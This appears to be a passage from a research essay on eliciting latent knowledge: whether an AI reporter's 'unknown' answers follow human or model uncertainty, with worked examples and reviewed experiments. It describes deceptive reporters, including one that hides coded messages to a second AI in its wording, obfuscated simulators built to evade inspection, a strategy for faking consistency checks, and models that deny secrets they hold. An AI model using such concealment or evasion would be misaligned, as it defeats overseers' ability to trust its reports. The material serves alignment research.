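But the method finds only distinctions that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, as expected, since nobody had told the model about this preference. The worry for ELK is that "what a person would believe" may stand out more than "what is true".

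*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of failure more widely. It compared unsupervised methods, including CCS and a method related to that of Wen and colleagues that needs less compute, with methods that train on easy labelled questions. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing such distractions by grouping similar internal states and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their tests and didn't think it changed their conclusions.

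Canavan and colleagues' most relevant test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. A good method should give confident scores on the mathematics and scores near the middle on the political claims. The researchers measured how much of the spread in each method's scores came from the mathematics. Equal confidence on both would give 50 per cent. None of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60 per cent, though some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The methods gave confident scores to political claims for which "unknown" would have been the right response. The researchers admit that the mixture was artificial, and they did not test methods that retrain the whole model.

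Canavan and colleagues also studied imbalanced data, a challenge the SmartVault would pose because 900 of its 1,000 plans are safe. They used computer commands, nearly all of them harmless, and tested whether methods could rank harmless commands above malicious ones. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were harmless, no method that used those examples ranked a random pair correctly more than 75 per cent of the time. A probe trained only on easy labelled comparisons of numbers ranked 87 per cent of pairs correctly with a large model, but 67 per cent with a small one.

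### Rewarding the student's own confidence

Trainers can also combine a confidence term with human labels, so that the labels indicate the task and the term stops the model from copying the labels' mistakes. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small language model stood in for the human supervisor and labelled examples for a larger model, the student. The researchers measured how much of the gap the student closed between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. If those are 60 and 90 per cent, a student that reaches 75 per cent has closed half the gap.

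In ordinary training, the student's target for each question is the probability that the supervisor gave. The auxiliary confidence loss changes the target to

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded answer, rose gradually from 0 to 0.75. At 0.75, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30 per cent and the student gives it 90 per cent, the student's target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5 per cent, so the student can keep disagreeing with the supervisor. But if both are at about 50 per cent and the student's answer rounds up, the target is about 87.5 per cent. The term makes an unsure student confident whether or not it has grounds for confidence.

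Over 22 language datasets, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered by the largest student with the smallest supervisor from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The student also agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer of its mistakes. In a few cases, it matched the true labels better than the supervisor's labels it had trained on. Copying also makes accuracy fall late in training, as the student begins to learn the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, using the true labels to decide when to stop recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap in ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the confidence loss had already prevented much of this decline.

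Here too, the researchers guarded against trivial solutions. They set the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of the answers in each batch became "yes", which stops a student that leans towards "yes" from rounding every answer to "yes". This suited their datasets, which had equal numbers of each answer, but in the SmartVault it would round at least 400 safe plans to "no". For unequal datasets, the researchers say trainers should work out the proportion of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions. But a supervisor who has seen 1,000 convincing videos would predict "yes" every time, and a cutoff based on those predictions would push the student towards the human simulator.

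Later results are weaker. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI notes that OpenAI had also seen little effect at about this size, so the result doesn't contradict the original. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement with the much older GPT-2 models.

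*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) points to a drawback of the confidence loss. The researchers could not change the loss of the commercial model they were training, so they imitated the confidence loss by giving each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. Accuracy improved, but the strong model learned less of the style that the teacher was meant to pass on. A loss term that reinforces what a model already tends to say makes it harder for the supervisor to teach something different. The confidence loss would therefore probably interfere with teaching a reporter when to say "unknown".

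The OpenAI experiments may also have been easier than the real problem. Even without the confidence loss, the students were surprisingly bad at copying the supervisors' errors, and larger students copied them less. Human errors may be easier to learn than the supervisors' errors, especially for a model trained on a lot of human writing. The students had also been trained on text by people who could do the tasks, but nobody has written about tampering that no human understands.

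### Varied answers and useful answers

A reporter that always says "unknown" is completely predictable. The Alignment Research Center received several proposals to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. Such rewards would count against constant abstention and against a human simulator that says "yes" whenever the video looks good.

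ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who watches the video thinks the diamond has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. The reporter could say "no" to one plan in ten, choosing which ones by some arbitrary detail of the predictor's state. Its answers vary and change with the state, but they have nothing to do with the diamond. Of the 100 plans that lose it, about 90 would still get a "yes".

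If trainers reward only unpredictability, random answers can score higher than honest ones. One in seven of the 700 unchecked plans loses the diamond, so a reporter that always gave the true answer would convey about 0.59 bits of information per plan (a bit is the information in one fair coin toss), while one that answered by tossing a coin would convey a full bit.

A natural improvement is to reward useful information. Trainers could give the reporter's answers to a second AI with its own task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state or forecasting what the sensors will show, and reward the reporter according to how well the second AI does. Constant abstention would get no reward because it gives the second AI no information, and random-looking answers would be hard for the second AI to use.

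The two AIs can, however, develop a code. A reporter could put information into its choice of words without changing the meaning of its answers, even if it always abstained. If it can say "unknown", "I don't know", "unclear" or "can't tell", each reply can carry two bits, and 700 replies can carry 1,400. A person who read them would see only a reporter that never answered, while the second AI could be doing very well.

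Trainers could allow just one wording, but the reporter could then use arbitrary answers to unchecked questions as the code. They could also require the answers to be consistent with each other, which makes inventing them much harder. ARC replies that the reporter may still have enough freedom to encode a message by choosing among complete, consistent stories about the world. For example, it could encode one in its answers about the far side of the Moon, which the video doesn't show. Trainers can avoid irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether tampering took place. ARC thought that assuming a reporter could do this efficiently was a substantial extra assumption, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

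### Simplicity and speed

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing the reporter's complexity and computing time to discourage the human simulator. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones and can reuse work the predictor has already done. Their counterexample is a predictor so large, or so different from human thinking, that translation becomes more complicated than simulating a person.

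Neither side of that argument helps against a reporter that always answers "unknown". Such a reporter needs no dictionary, no model of people and no access to the predictor. No reporter is simpler or faster, although one that always answers "yes" is equally simple and fast. Only the points for checked questions count against constant abstention, so if trainers make the penalty heavy enough to outweigh those points, they will get a reporter that always abstains.

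A lighter penalty can still favour selective abstention. Suppose the direct translator needs 2 units of computing time for each of the 300 plans people can follow and 10 for each of the other 700, or 7,600 in all. A human simulator needs 5 units for every plan, or 5,000. A selective abstainer needs 2 units for each plan people can follow and 1 unit to recognise each of the others, or 1,300. If trainers deduct a hundredth of a point per unit, the abstainer scores 287, the human simulator 250 and the direct translator 224. The numbers are invented, but the abstainer will usually score highest because it skips the questions that take the most computing time.

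Deducting a tenth of a point per "unknown" lowers the abstainer to 217 and the direct translator to 219, which puts the human simulator ahead of both. A reporter that always says "yes" scores even higher, getting full marks because all 300 checked plans are safe. To lower its score, trainers would need some checked plans in which the diamond is plainly gone. If 50 of the 300 were like that, always saying "yes" would score 250 − 50 × 4 = 50 points.

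Methods that look for coherent answers also favour simplicity. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers by their joint probability under a model that predicts each answer from those before it. They prove that maximising coherence amounts to penalising the length of the answers' shortest description, as measured by the pretrained model. A long run of "unknown" has a very short description. If the model predicts each of 1,000 such answers with 99 per cent probability, the description takes about 14.5 bits, compared with about 152 bits for 1,000 honest answers predicted with 90 per cent probability each.

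Qiu and colleagues combine coherence with accuracy on some labelled examples. This would penalize a reporter that always answers "unknown", but not one that answers the labelled examples correctly and abstains on others. Their guarantee also depends on how well the pretrained model approximates the source of the true answers, and a model that learned mostly from people might not be a reliable guide to tampering that no person understands.

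There is little experimental evidence on simplicity penalties in this setting. The OpenAI researchers tried several standard techniques for limiting how far training can change a student or how closely it can fit the labels, and found no significant improvement. They note that these techniques may matter more when the student is good at copying its supervisor.

Other penalties that ARC has considered were also aimed at the human simulator, and most of them cost a constant abstainer nothing.

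| What trainers penalise | Why it might count against a human simulator | Cost to constant "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Using late steps of the predictor's computation | It has to wait for the forecast video | None, because it uses no steps |
| Abrupt changes of answer between similar situations | Its answer flips when a theft becomes just too quick to see | None, because its answer never changes |
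| Inconsistent answers across situations | It reports tampering only where people could notice it | None, because it never makes a claim about the vault |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | The highest possible, because it works with every predictor |

For the second row, ARC describes a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "no" for the first nine attempts and "yes" for the tenth, although almost nothing has changed. A selective abstainer would switch from "no" to "unknown" at the same point, which trainers might well treat as a smaller jump. ARC objects that the predictor's own description of the world may be full of jumps. If it stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes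 its state but greatly changes the facts, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

Of the four penalties, only the one in the last row counts heavily against constant abstention. A direct translator depends on exactly how its predictor stores information, so it gives gibberish when trainers connect it to a different one. "Unknown" sounds equally plausible with any predictor. To avoid the penalty, an abstainer would have to memorise what its own predictor looks like, say "unknown" when connected to it and talk nonsense otherwise. It would then no longer be simple, so a complexity penalty would count against it. Christiano and colleagues point out, however, that an enormous predictor can still have a short description, like a simulation of many atoms that all obey the same few laws. An abstainer could memorise that description with little added complexity, while the direct translator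 would still have to find the diamond among the atoms.

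## Testing whether "unknown" follows human or model uncertainty

The proposed test is to collect discordant questions, on which only the person or only the predictor is sure, and see whose uncertainty predicts when the reporter answers "unknown". Trainers don't need to know the correct answers, but they do need to measure how sure the person and the predictor are.

A weather example from Friedl and colleagues can supply both kinds of discordant question. An AI uses a weather station's measurements to answer questions, and it learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A person who reads the same measurements but doesn't know this is sure that the air is still, while the AI is unsure. The station doesn't measure sunshine, so the person can't say whether the sun is out, but the AI may be able to infer it from the other measurements.

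### An invented example with 400 questions

Suppose trainers ask a direct translator and a human simulator that has learned to say "unknown" the same 400 questions, 100 in each of the four combinations. Neither reporter fits its pattern perfectly, partly because the trainers sometimes misjudge who is sure.

| Person | Model | Translator's "unknown" answers | Simulator's "unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
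| Sure | Sure | 5 | 5 |
| Sure | Unsure | 60 | 30 |
| Unsure | Sure | 30 | 60 |
| Unsure | Unsure | 90 | 90 |

Each reporter abstains 185 times, so their coverage is the same. Trainers can tell them apart only by the questions in the two middle rows. Asking more questions like those in the first and last rows wouldn't help.

The difference would be hard to see in an ordinary sample of questions, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for the model too. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 questions are discordant, 50 of each kind, and that half of the rest are easy for both and half are hard for both. At the rates in the table, the translator abstains on 84 per cent of the questions that people are unsure about and 10.5 per cent of the others, while the simulator abstains on 87 and 7.5 per cent. Trainers who looked only at human uncertainty might conclude that the honest translator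 was copying people.

### The evidence from ten questions

Now suppose the trainers ask a new reporter ten questions on which the person is unsure and the model is sure. It abstains on six. To compare the two explanations, they divide the probability of this result for a simulator, which abstains 60 per cent of the time, by its probability for a translator, which abstains 30 per cent of the time:

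(0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) / (0.3⁶ × 0.7⁴) ≈ 6.8

The result favours the simulator by about 7 to 1. Each abstention doubles the odds that the reporter is a simulator, and each answer multiplies them by 4/7. Five abstentions would favour the simulator by about 2 to 1, and three would favour the translator by about 6 to 1.

The probability that the reporter is a simulator depends both on these odds and on what the trainers believed beforehand. Six abstentions raise it to 87 per cent if the trainers thought a simulator and a translator equally likely, and to 43 per cent if they expected only one reporter in ten to be a simulator.

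The calculation also treats the ten questions as independent. If all ten concern the same trick with the camera, the reporter's answers may all be right or all be wrong, in which case the trainers learn little more than they would from one question.

Ten more questions, on which the person is sure and the model is not, would add to the evidence. By the rates in the table, three abstentions on these ten would favour the simulator by about another 6 to 1, bringing the combined odds to about 43 to 1. The new questions also help to rule out selective abstention. A selective abstainer can look just like a simulator on the original ten, but it should abstain on most of the new ones, whereas the simulator usually gives the person's confident answer.

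### Whether a human simulator would abstain

The test assumes that a simulator says "unknown" when the person it simulates is unsure, but it may not have learned to do this. In the baseline strategy of Christiano and colleagues, people label only the cases they are very confident about, so the training data contain no examples of an unsure person. A simulator trained on these labels might always give the person's best guess. It would then not abstain on any of the ten questions and would seem more forthcoming than an honest reporter.

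A simulator is more likely to reveal a person's doubts if trainers ask it for probabilities. Christiano and colleagues give an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor models individual cells, but people see only the number of live cells in each large block and explain the changing counts in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally.

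Suppose the question is how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place. The direct translator adds up the predictor's probabilities for all the histories of the grid in which the matching pattern of cells is there. The simulator takes each history h that the predictor considers possible, works out the counts that people would see, and calculates

sum over h of P(h according to the predictor) × P(object according to a person who sees the counts in h).

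The simulator's answer therefore depends on both the model's uncertainty and the human's. In the SmartVault, the predictor might give equal chances to a video in which the diamond stays put and one in which a robber carries it away. A person would give the diamond a 98 per cent chance of being safe after watching the first video and a 2 per cent chance after watching the second. The simulator would report 50 per cent, although the person would be nearly certain after watching either video. To avoid mistaking that 50 per cent for honest uncertainty, trainers should ask about one specific forecast video at a time.

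### Telling the two uncertainties apart

The test also needs enough questions on which people and models differ. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared the uncertainty of 30 small open language models with that of people who answered the same questions. They calculated the models' uncertainty from the probabilities of possible next words. For people, they mainly used the entropy of the group's answers, scaled from 0 if everyone chooses the same option to 1 if people divide equally among all the options.

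The correlations were generally positive but weak to moderate, and they varied with the model and the task. This is encouraging for the test, because weaker correlations make the effects of human and model uncertainty easier to separate. If the two have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is multiplied by about 1/(1 − r²), compared with no correlation. That factor is 1.1 when r is 0.3 and 5.3 when r is 0.9, so at 0.9 trainers would need about five times as many questions for the same precision.

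Group entropy is an imperfect measure of a person's doubt. If half the group is certain of one answer and half of another, the entropy is high although nobody would say "unknown". Moore and colleagues therefore also used response time to measure individual uncertainty, but it matched the models' uncertainty less consistently than entropy did. When the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, response time had almost no significant correlation with their uncertainty. It was the only human measure for those questions, so the result doesn't show that the link between human and model uncertainty disappears in free text.

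The outcome also depends on how trainers measure the model's uncertainty. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) identified nine measures that correlated especially strongly with the uncertainty of human groups on multiple-choice questions. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, found that some measures that agreed well with human uncertainty agreed less in larger models. Trainers who chose a measure because it seemed to match human uncertainty would find fewer questions on which people and the model differ, and might miss real differences.

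Mathematics problems provide the closest evidence that human and model uncertainty can be separated. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary school students' results. They also measured how often language models solved each problem over several attempts. They then trained linear probes to predict both the human difficulty ratings and the model's success rates from the model's internal state before it began its answer.

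The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the weaker probe, for success rate, still predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. When this model reasoned for longer, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. More capable predictors may therefore provide more discordant questions.

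Human difficulty seems easier to read from a model's internal state than model difficulty, so a reporter learning when to say "unknown" might pick up the human signal instead. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) had found a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.88 for human ratings of competition problems and 0.58 for difficulty scores derived from language models on school problems. The paper suggests that noisy model scores may be part of the reason. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared both kinds of difficulty on the same problems, and made 50 attempts per problem with the smaller models, so noise is less likely to explain the whole gap in their results. They also report that models spend more computation on problems that people find hard, even when the models solve them reliably.

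Selecting discordant questions also tends to select questions on which the model's uncertainty was mismeasured. Suppose people are unsure about 1,000 questions and the predictor is sure about 200 of them. A measure that is right 90 per cent of the time labels 180 of those 200 "sure", but also 80 of the other 800. The model is therefore unsure about roughly 31 per cent of the questions labelled "sure", and an honest translator rightly abstains on them. This is enough to explain the translator's 30 per cent abstention rate in the example. If the measure is right only 80 per cent of the time, the share rises to 50 per cent, and six abstentions in ten questions favour the simulator by just 1.2 to 1.

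### Other reasons for the same pattern

A direct translator may have learned to answer "unknown" whenever a person would be unsure, even though it would still find the answer in the predictor's state. Its trainers might have rewarded "unknown" when a human reviewer couldn't confirm the answer, perhaps out of caution. To identify such a reporter, trainers could drop this rule and ask again. The translator could then give correct answers that people don't know, while a simulator could offer only a person's best guess.

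The operator loses the same information in both cases until the trainers change the rule. But a deferring translator has already learned to read the predictor, so it should be much easier to correct.

A question may also be unclear in the model's terms, like the earlier one about the strawberry assembled atom by atom. People are often unsure about such borderline objects too, so the reporter's "unknown" would seem to follow human uncertainty. Trainers can reduce this problem by asking only about clear-cut cases, or by letting the reporter say a question is unclear.

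*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator is only one example of a reporter that reasons from the predictor's inputs instead of looking up what the predictor has computed. Like the simulator, other such reporters may be easier to learn than a translator, but they need not model people or aim to please them. They may answer wrongly or abstain because they learned to reason by training on human-level questions and can't answer much harder ones.

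A reporter that reasons out its own answers would say "unknown" when it is uncertain itself, which may differ from when a person or the predictor is uncertain. Its uncertainty would often resemble human uncertainty, since a reporter trained on questions people can answer is likely to find other questions hard. To distinguish it from a reporter that simulates an ordinary person, trainers could use questions that are hard for people but easy for a machine that reasons independently, such as a long calculation with familiar rules. The simulator would abstain on these, while the self-reasoning reporter would answer. Both would probably fail when the answer depended on something only the predictor had computed.

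Asking more questions doesn't rule out these alternatives. If a reporter abstains on 60 of 100 discordant questions, the formula gives odds of more than 200 million to 1 for a simulator over a translator. But a deferring translator that also abstains 60 per cent of the time would explain the result equally well, so the odds between it and the simulator would still be even.

### Comparing answers across many inputs

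Christiano and colleagues consider a related way to expose a simulator, which is to look for patterns that appear only across many of its answers. They imagine a robber who will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Some plans include the repeated memory access from the earlier example. The predictor correctly assigns this a 49 per cent chance of tampering, while people think the chance is 1 per cent. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the vault really protects the diamond.

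Out of 1,000 such plans, the diamond appears safe in about 500. The direct translator reports tampering in about 490 and a safe diamond in about 10, with an overlap of about 5, as expected if the two are independent. A person who sees the diamond in its place considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, because both seemed to have a 1 per cent chance. The simulator therefore attributes about 250 of the 500 good videos to tampering and 250 to a successful defence, and almost never reports both. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 62 plans.

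People use one explanation to rule out the other, which produces the negative correlation. Each of the simulator's answers seems reasonable for its video, but the pattern across 1,000 plans suggests that they come from a different model than the one that made the predictions. Trainers could penalise such patterns.

If the simulator may answer "unknown", it could abstain on both questions in all 500 of these videos, since the person gives each explanation about a 50 per cent chance. That would leave no answers to correlate. Trainers could instead ask for probabilities or compare abstentions in closely matched cases. Christiano and colleagues mention a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and a tear that later reveals the screen. Trainers could compare a video in which the screen tears with one in which it doesn't. The predictor models the theft in both, but a person can detect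 it only in the first. A reporter that answers "no" when the screen tears and "unknown" when it stays whole is following or deferring to what the person can see. This is stronger evidence than a correlation among unrelated questions because matched videos let trainers change human uncertainty while keeping model uncertainty nearly constant.

A reporter could learn to pass these checks by playing what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". The reporter starts with the simulator's answers and searches for properties, such as the memory access, that would produce a suspicious correlation. It then shifts its answers in the opposite direction without contradicting the video, and repeats this for as many properties as necessary.

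To shift them the right way, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. Running the whole predictor on many inputs to do this might take more computation than honest translation, but a much smaller model might be enough to find the same mistakes. For example, suppose the person's model has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N, and the predictor has size 10¹² × N. The reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than a translator that had to search the predictor. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from conclusive, and they think some consistency check might still give direct translation a large advantage.

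### Looking for a model of people inside the reporter

A simulator must contain some description of how people think, so trainers could look for that description. The Alignment Research Center received several prize proposals based on this idea. One proposed training a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal state. Another proposed measuring how much trainers would have to change the reporter before it predicted people well.

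The prediction task must differ from answering the training questions correctly, or a good translator would succeed at it too. ARC suggests predicting people's answers when they are uncertain, or their estimates of their own uncertainty. For example, trainers could ask 200 people to watch a video and say how confident they are that the diamond is safe. If a small readout of the reporter's state accurately predicted the viewers' confidence, the reporter might be a simulator.

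However, ordinary language models would raise the same suspicion. Moore and colleagues trained linear readouts of models' internal states to predict the entropy of people's answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between predicted and actual entropy reached about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for measures based on the model's output. Models trained on human writing evidently represent some of what people find uncertain, whether or not they use it to answer questions. A reporter attached to such a model would have access to this information even if it were a perfect translator.

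Trainers would therefore have to show that the reporter uses the information. They could alter the part of its internal state that tracks human uncertainty, leave its estimate of model uncertainty alone, and see whether its abstentions change. Moore and colleagues suggest isolating these internal patterns so that researchers can strengthen or reverse them, but have not yet done so. If the abstentions changed, the reporter would be either copying people or deferring to them. Trainers would still need the test with changed rules to tell which.

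ARC's counterexample to the proposals is an obfuscated simulator, which gives the same answers as an ordinary one but is scrambled to hide how it works. Cryptographers think it may be possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that examining its code is no more useful than running it, but much simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat the proposals. Scrambling adds only limited complexity, so an obfuscated simulator could still be simpler and faster than a direct translator, and penalties for complexity wouldn't necessarily exclude it.

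This is a serious objection to using the method as a training penalty, because training would then favour simulators that the second model could not recognise. The objection matters less if trainers examine a finished reporter whose training never rewarded it for hiding. Such training would not particularly favour scrambled simulators, although an ordinary simulator's workings might still be too complicated for a simple readout.

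### Why a positive result says more

If trainers use the discordant-question test as a reward, it has the same weakness as penalising every "unknown". A simulator can avoid the penalty by giving people's best guesses, without learning anything from the predictor. If its abstention rate on these questions falls from 60 to 30 per cent, it matches the translator's rate, and the questions no longer help to distinguish the two.

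Even choosing among finished reporters can mislead the trainers. If they test 20 simulators on the same ten questions, the chance is about two in three that at least one will abstain on three or fewer by luck. Retesting the selected reporter on new questions would correct this mistake, but it wouldn't help if training had taught a simulator to guess on every question that looked discordant.

Because simulators may guess, a reassuring result is also much weaker evidence than a worrying one. Suppose half of simulators abstain on 60 per cent of the ten questions, and the other half never abstain because they learned from confident labels. Six or more abstentions count as a positive result, and three or fewer as a negative one.

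| Result on ten questions | Odds if every simulator can abstain | Odds if half always guess |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more abstentions | 13 to 1 for a simulator | 7 to 1 for a simulator |
| Three or fewer abstentions | 12 to 1 for a translator | 1.2 to 1 for a translator |

The negative result becomes almost useless as evidence, since every simulator that guesses also produces it, while the positive result keeps about half its strength. A positive result still needs follow-up tests for deference, unclear questions and independent reasoning, but trainers know what to look for. After a negative result, they would have to rule out every way a simulator might avoid abstaining, including ways they haven't thought of.

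### An experiment on trained reporters

No known experiment has applied this test to a trained reporter. The closest work is by Moore and colleagues and Lugoloobi and colleagues, who studied measures of uncertainty and difficulty but didn't train a reporter to say "unknown". Their results show that researchers can distinguish human from model uncertainty to some extent, but not which of the two a reporter's abstentions would follow.

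A direct experiment would start with a predictor that has information people lack, such as sensor readings they can't interpret. Researchers would ask people how confident they are in each answer and separately estimate the predictor's confidence, using a method already tested on questions with verified answers. They would then choose several hundred questions on varied subjects, half where only people are confident and half where only the predictor is. They would keep the correct answers out of training and use them later to check whether a reporter had knowledge it didn't report.

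Researchers would also need reporters whose workings they already knew. They could build a simulator by giving it only the evidence people see and training it on people's answers, including "unknown". A self-reasoning reporter would get the same evidence but learn from correct answers. To build a translator, they could train a reporter on the predictor's state, with labels that match the predictor's own answers and confidence. They could also make a second version that defers to people. A selective abstainer would answer only the questions the researchers had marked as checked. Each reporter's abstention rates on new questions would replace the invented figures of 60 and 30 per cent.

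The researchers could then test reporters trained in the usual way, whose workings they didn't know. They could also train two reporters on the same predictor, one with labels from nurses and the other with labels from electricians. If both learned to translate, they should abstain on the same questions. If they learned to copy people, the one trained on nurses' labels should say "unknown" more often about wiring, and the one trained on electricians' labels more often about medicine, even when the predictor was equally sure about both.

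## Measuring what a model knows while it says "unknown"

To show that an "unknown" is dishonest, an operator needs evidence from outside the reporter that the predictor knew the answer. Output alone is also a poor guide to what a language model knows. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) points out that a model that refuses to answer may still hold the knowledge in its internal state, which a test of its answers will miss.

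A method for finding hidden knowledge must also avoid finding it where there is none. To check this, researchers need questions that the model certainly can't answer, but nobody can search everything a large model was trained on. *The Geometry of Ignorance* therefore uses invented names that nobody has written about. If a method reports that a model knows something about one of them, the method is wrong.

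### Behaviour that depends on the fact

A predictor's forecasts can show what it knows. Suppose a plan ends with a photograph of the diamond taped over the camera lens, and the reporter answers "unknown" when the operator asks about the diamond. The forecast video shows a diamond whether or not the real one is still there. But the operator can ask for a forecast of a longer plan, in which a fan then blows on the camera. If the new forecast shows the photograph falling off and an empty pedestal behind it, the predictor had modeled the theft. The operator learns this without running the plan or trusting the reporter. However, someone has to think of adding the fan, and if the tampering is beyond human understanding, nobody will know which extra step would expose it.

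Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used this kind of dependence to show that their models knew something they denied knowing. They trained three types of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another gives advice suited to a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender. The last follows an instruction written in a simple code but refuses to reveal what it says. Each model then did a task that required its secret, such as choosing between two answers when the right one depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as untrained versions that had been told the secret. Untrained versions without the secret scored at or barely above chance.

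A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secrets. The most effective technique was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This revealed the gender and the coded instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. It worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. Asking for it in another language helped.

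Information from inside the models helped the auditor less. When someone asks such a model directly for its secret, it can refuse without retrieving the secret, which often leaves nothing to read in its internal state. A selective abstainer might do the same if it answers "unknown" as soon as it detects a long plan. But the predictor still has to forecast the video, so its state should contain the diamond's position even if the reporter never retrieves it. Investigators should therefore examine the predictor as well as the reporter.

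Models built to keep a secret may be unusually easy to expose. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three types of model on narrow data, which left such strong traces of the secret that methods using the models' internals looked unrealistically good. They later added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided the problem by studying models that were not built for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often refuse questions about these subjects or answer with falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly. The researchers chose 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 true facts that a good answer might include.

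Over ten responses to each question, the smaller of the two main models gave 26 per cent of the facts before it was trained on general examples of honesty and 73 per cent afterwards. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from what the model already knew. Showing the model examples of truthful answers also worked, as did having it continue a text instead of replying in a chat. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, although no method removed every falsehood.

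Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was among the best techniques on the models of Cywiński and colleagues, but it did badly on the censored models. The newer result replaces the earlier one because the censored models are a better guide to systems that nobody designed as a test.

The researchers could recognise the hidden facts because they had a list of them from an uncensored model. An operator who drew new claims out of the SmartVault's predictor would have no such list. Pressure to answer can also produce guesses, so an answer given under pressure shows knowledge only if someone can tell that it is right.

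### Forced choice

Clinicians face a similar problem with people who may be faking memory loss. They can ask questions with two possible answers and insist on a choice. On 50 such questions, a person who remembers nothing should get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 15 or fewer is about 1 in 300. A score that low suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. A score of about 25 doesn't show that the memory loss is real, because someone faking it could choose answers by tossing a coin.

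People can also feign ignorance more subtly. Matan Mazor and colleagues showed players the ships' locations in Battleship, or the hidden word in Hangman, and asked them to play as though they didn't know. The pretenders took about as many guesses as genuine players, and other people couldn't tell the two groups apart, though statistical analysis still found traces of overacting.

The same arithmetic applies to models. If a model gets all of 40 four-option questions wrong, ignorance is a poor explanation, since random guessing would do this about once in 100,000 attempts. Investigators can also put each question in a fresh conversation, so the model can't count its wrong answers and add some right ones to compensate, as a person might. But a model that picks options at random, or always picks the first, will avoid a suspiciously low score. The Battleship results also suggest that investigators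 should analyse many answers statistically rather than rely on someone reading a few transcripts.

A forced choice can also reveal knowledge through high scores, as it did in Che and colleagues' experiments with a small Qwen model that had almost stopped answering. Training had only discouraged the model from answering, so it had no incentive to fake a low score.

Investigators need the right answers to calculate the score, whether it is suspiciously low or revealingly high. If they force the reporter to say "yes" or "no" about the 700 SmartVault plans that nobody can check, they can't score its answers. They could score a forced-choice test made up of checked questions, but a reporter that behaves well on those questions would also pass the test.

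### Agreement across repeated answers

Investigators can ask a model the same question many times and compare its answers without knowing which is right. A model that is making something up will often vary its answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. A model that gives the same date in 95 attempts out of 100 probably has a settled answer. If it says "unknown" all 100 times, investigators have nothing to compare until they make it choose an answer or write the start of its reply themselves.

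A consistent answer can still be false. A human simulator, for example, would say every time that the diamond is safe. A censored model may repeat the official version in most of its responses, in which case the rare exceptions are more informative than the majority. If it mentions a suppressed fact in 5 per cent of its responses, the fact has a 40 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. But repeated sampling helps only if the fact is too specific to come up by luck. Over a hundred attempts, a model that knows nothing about the diamond will probably say both "yes" and "no".

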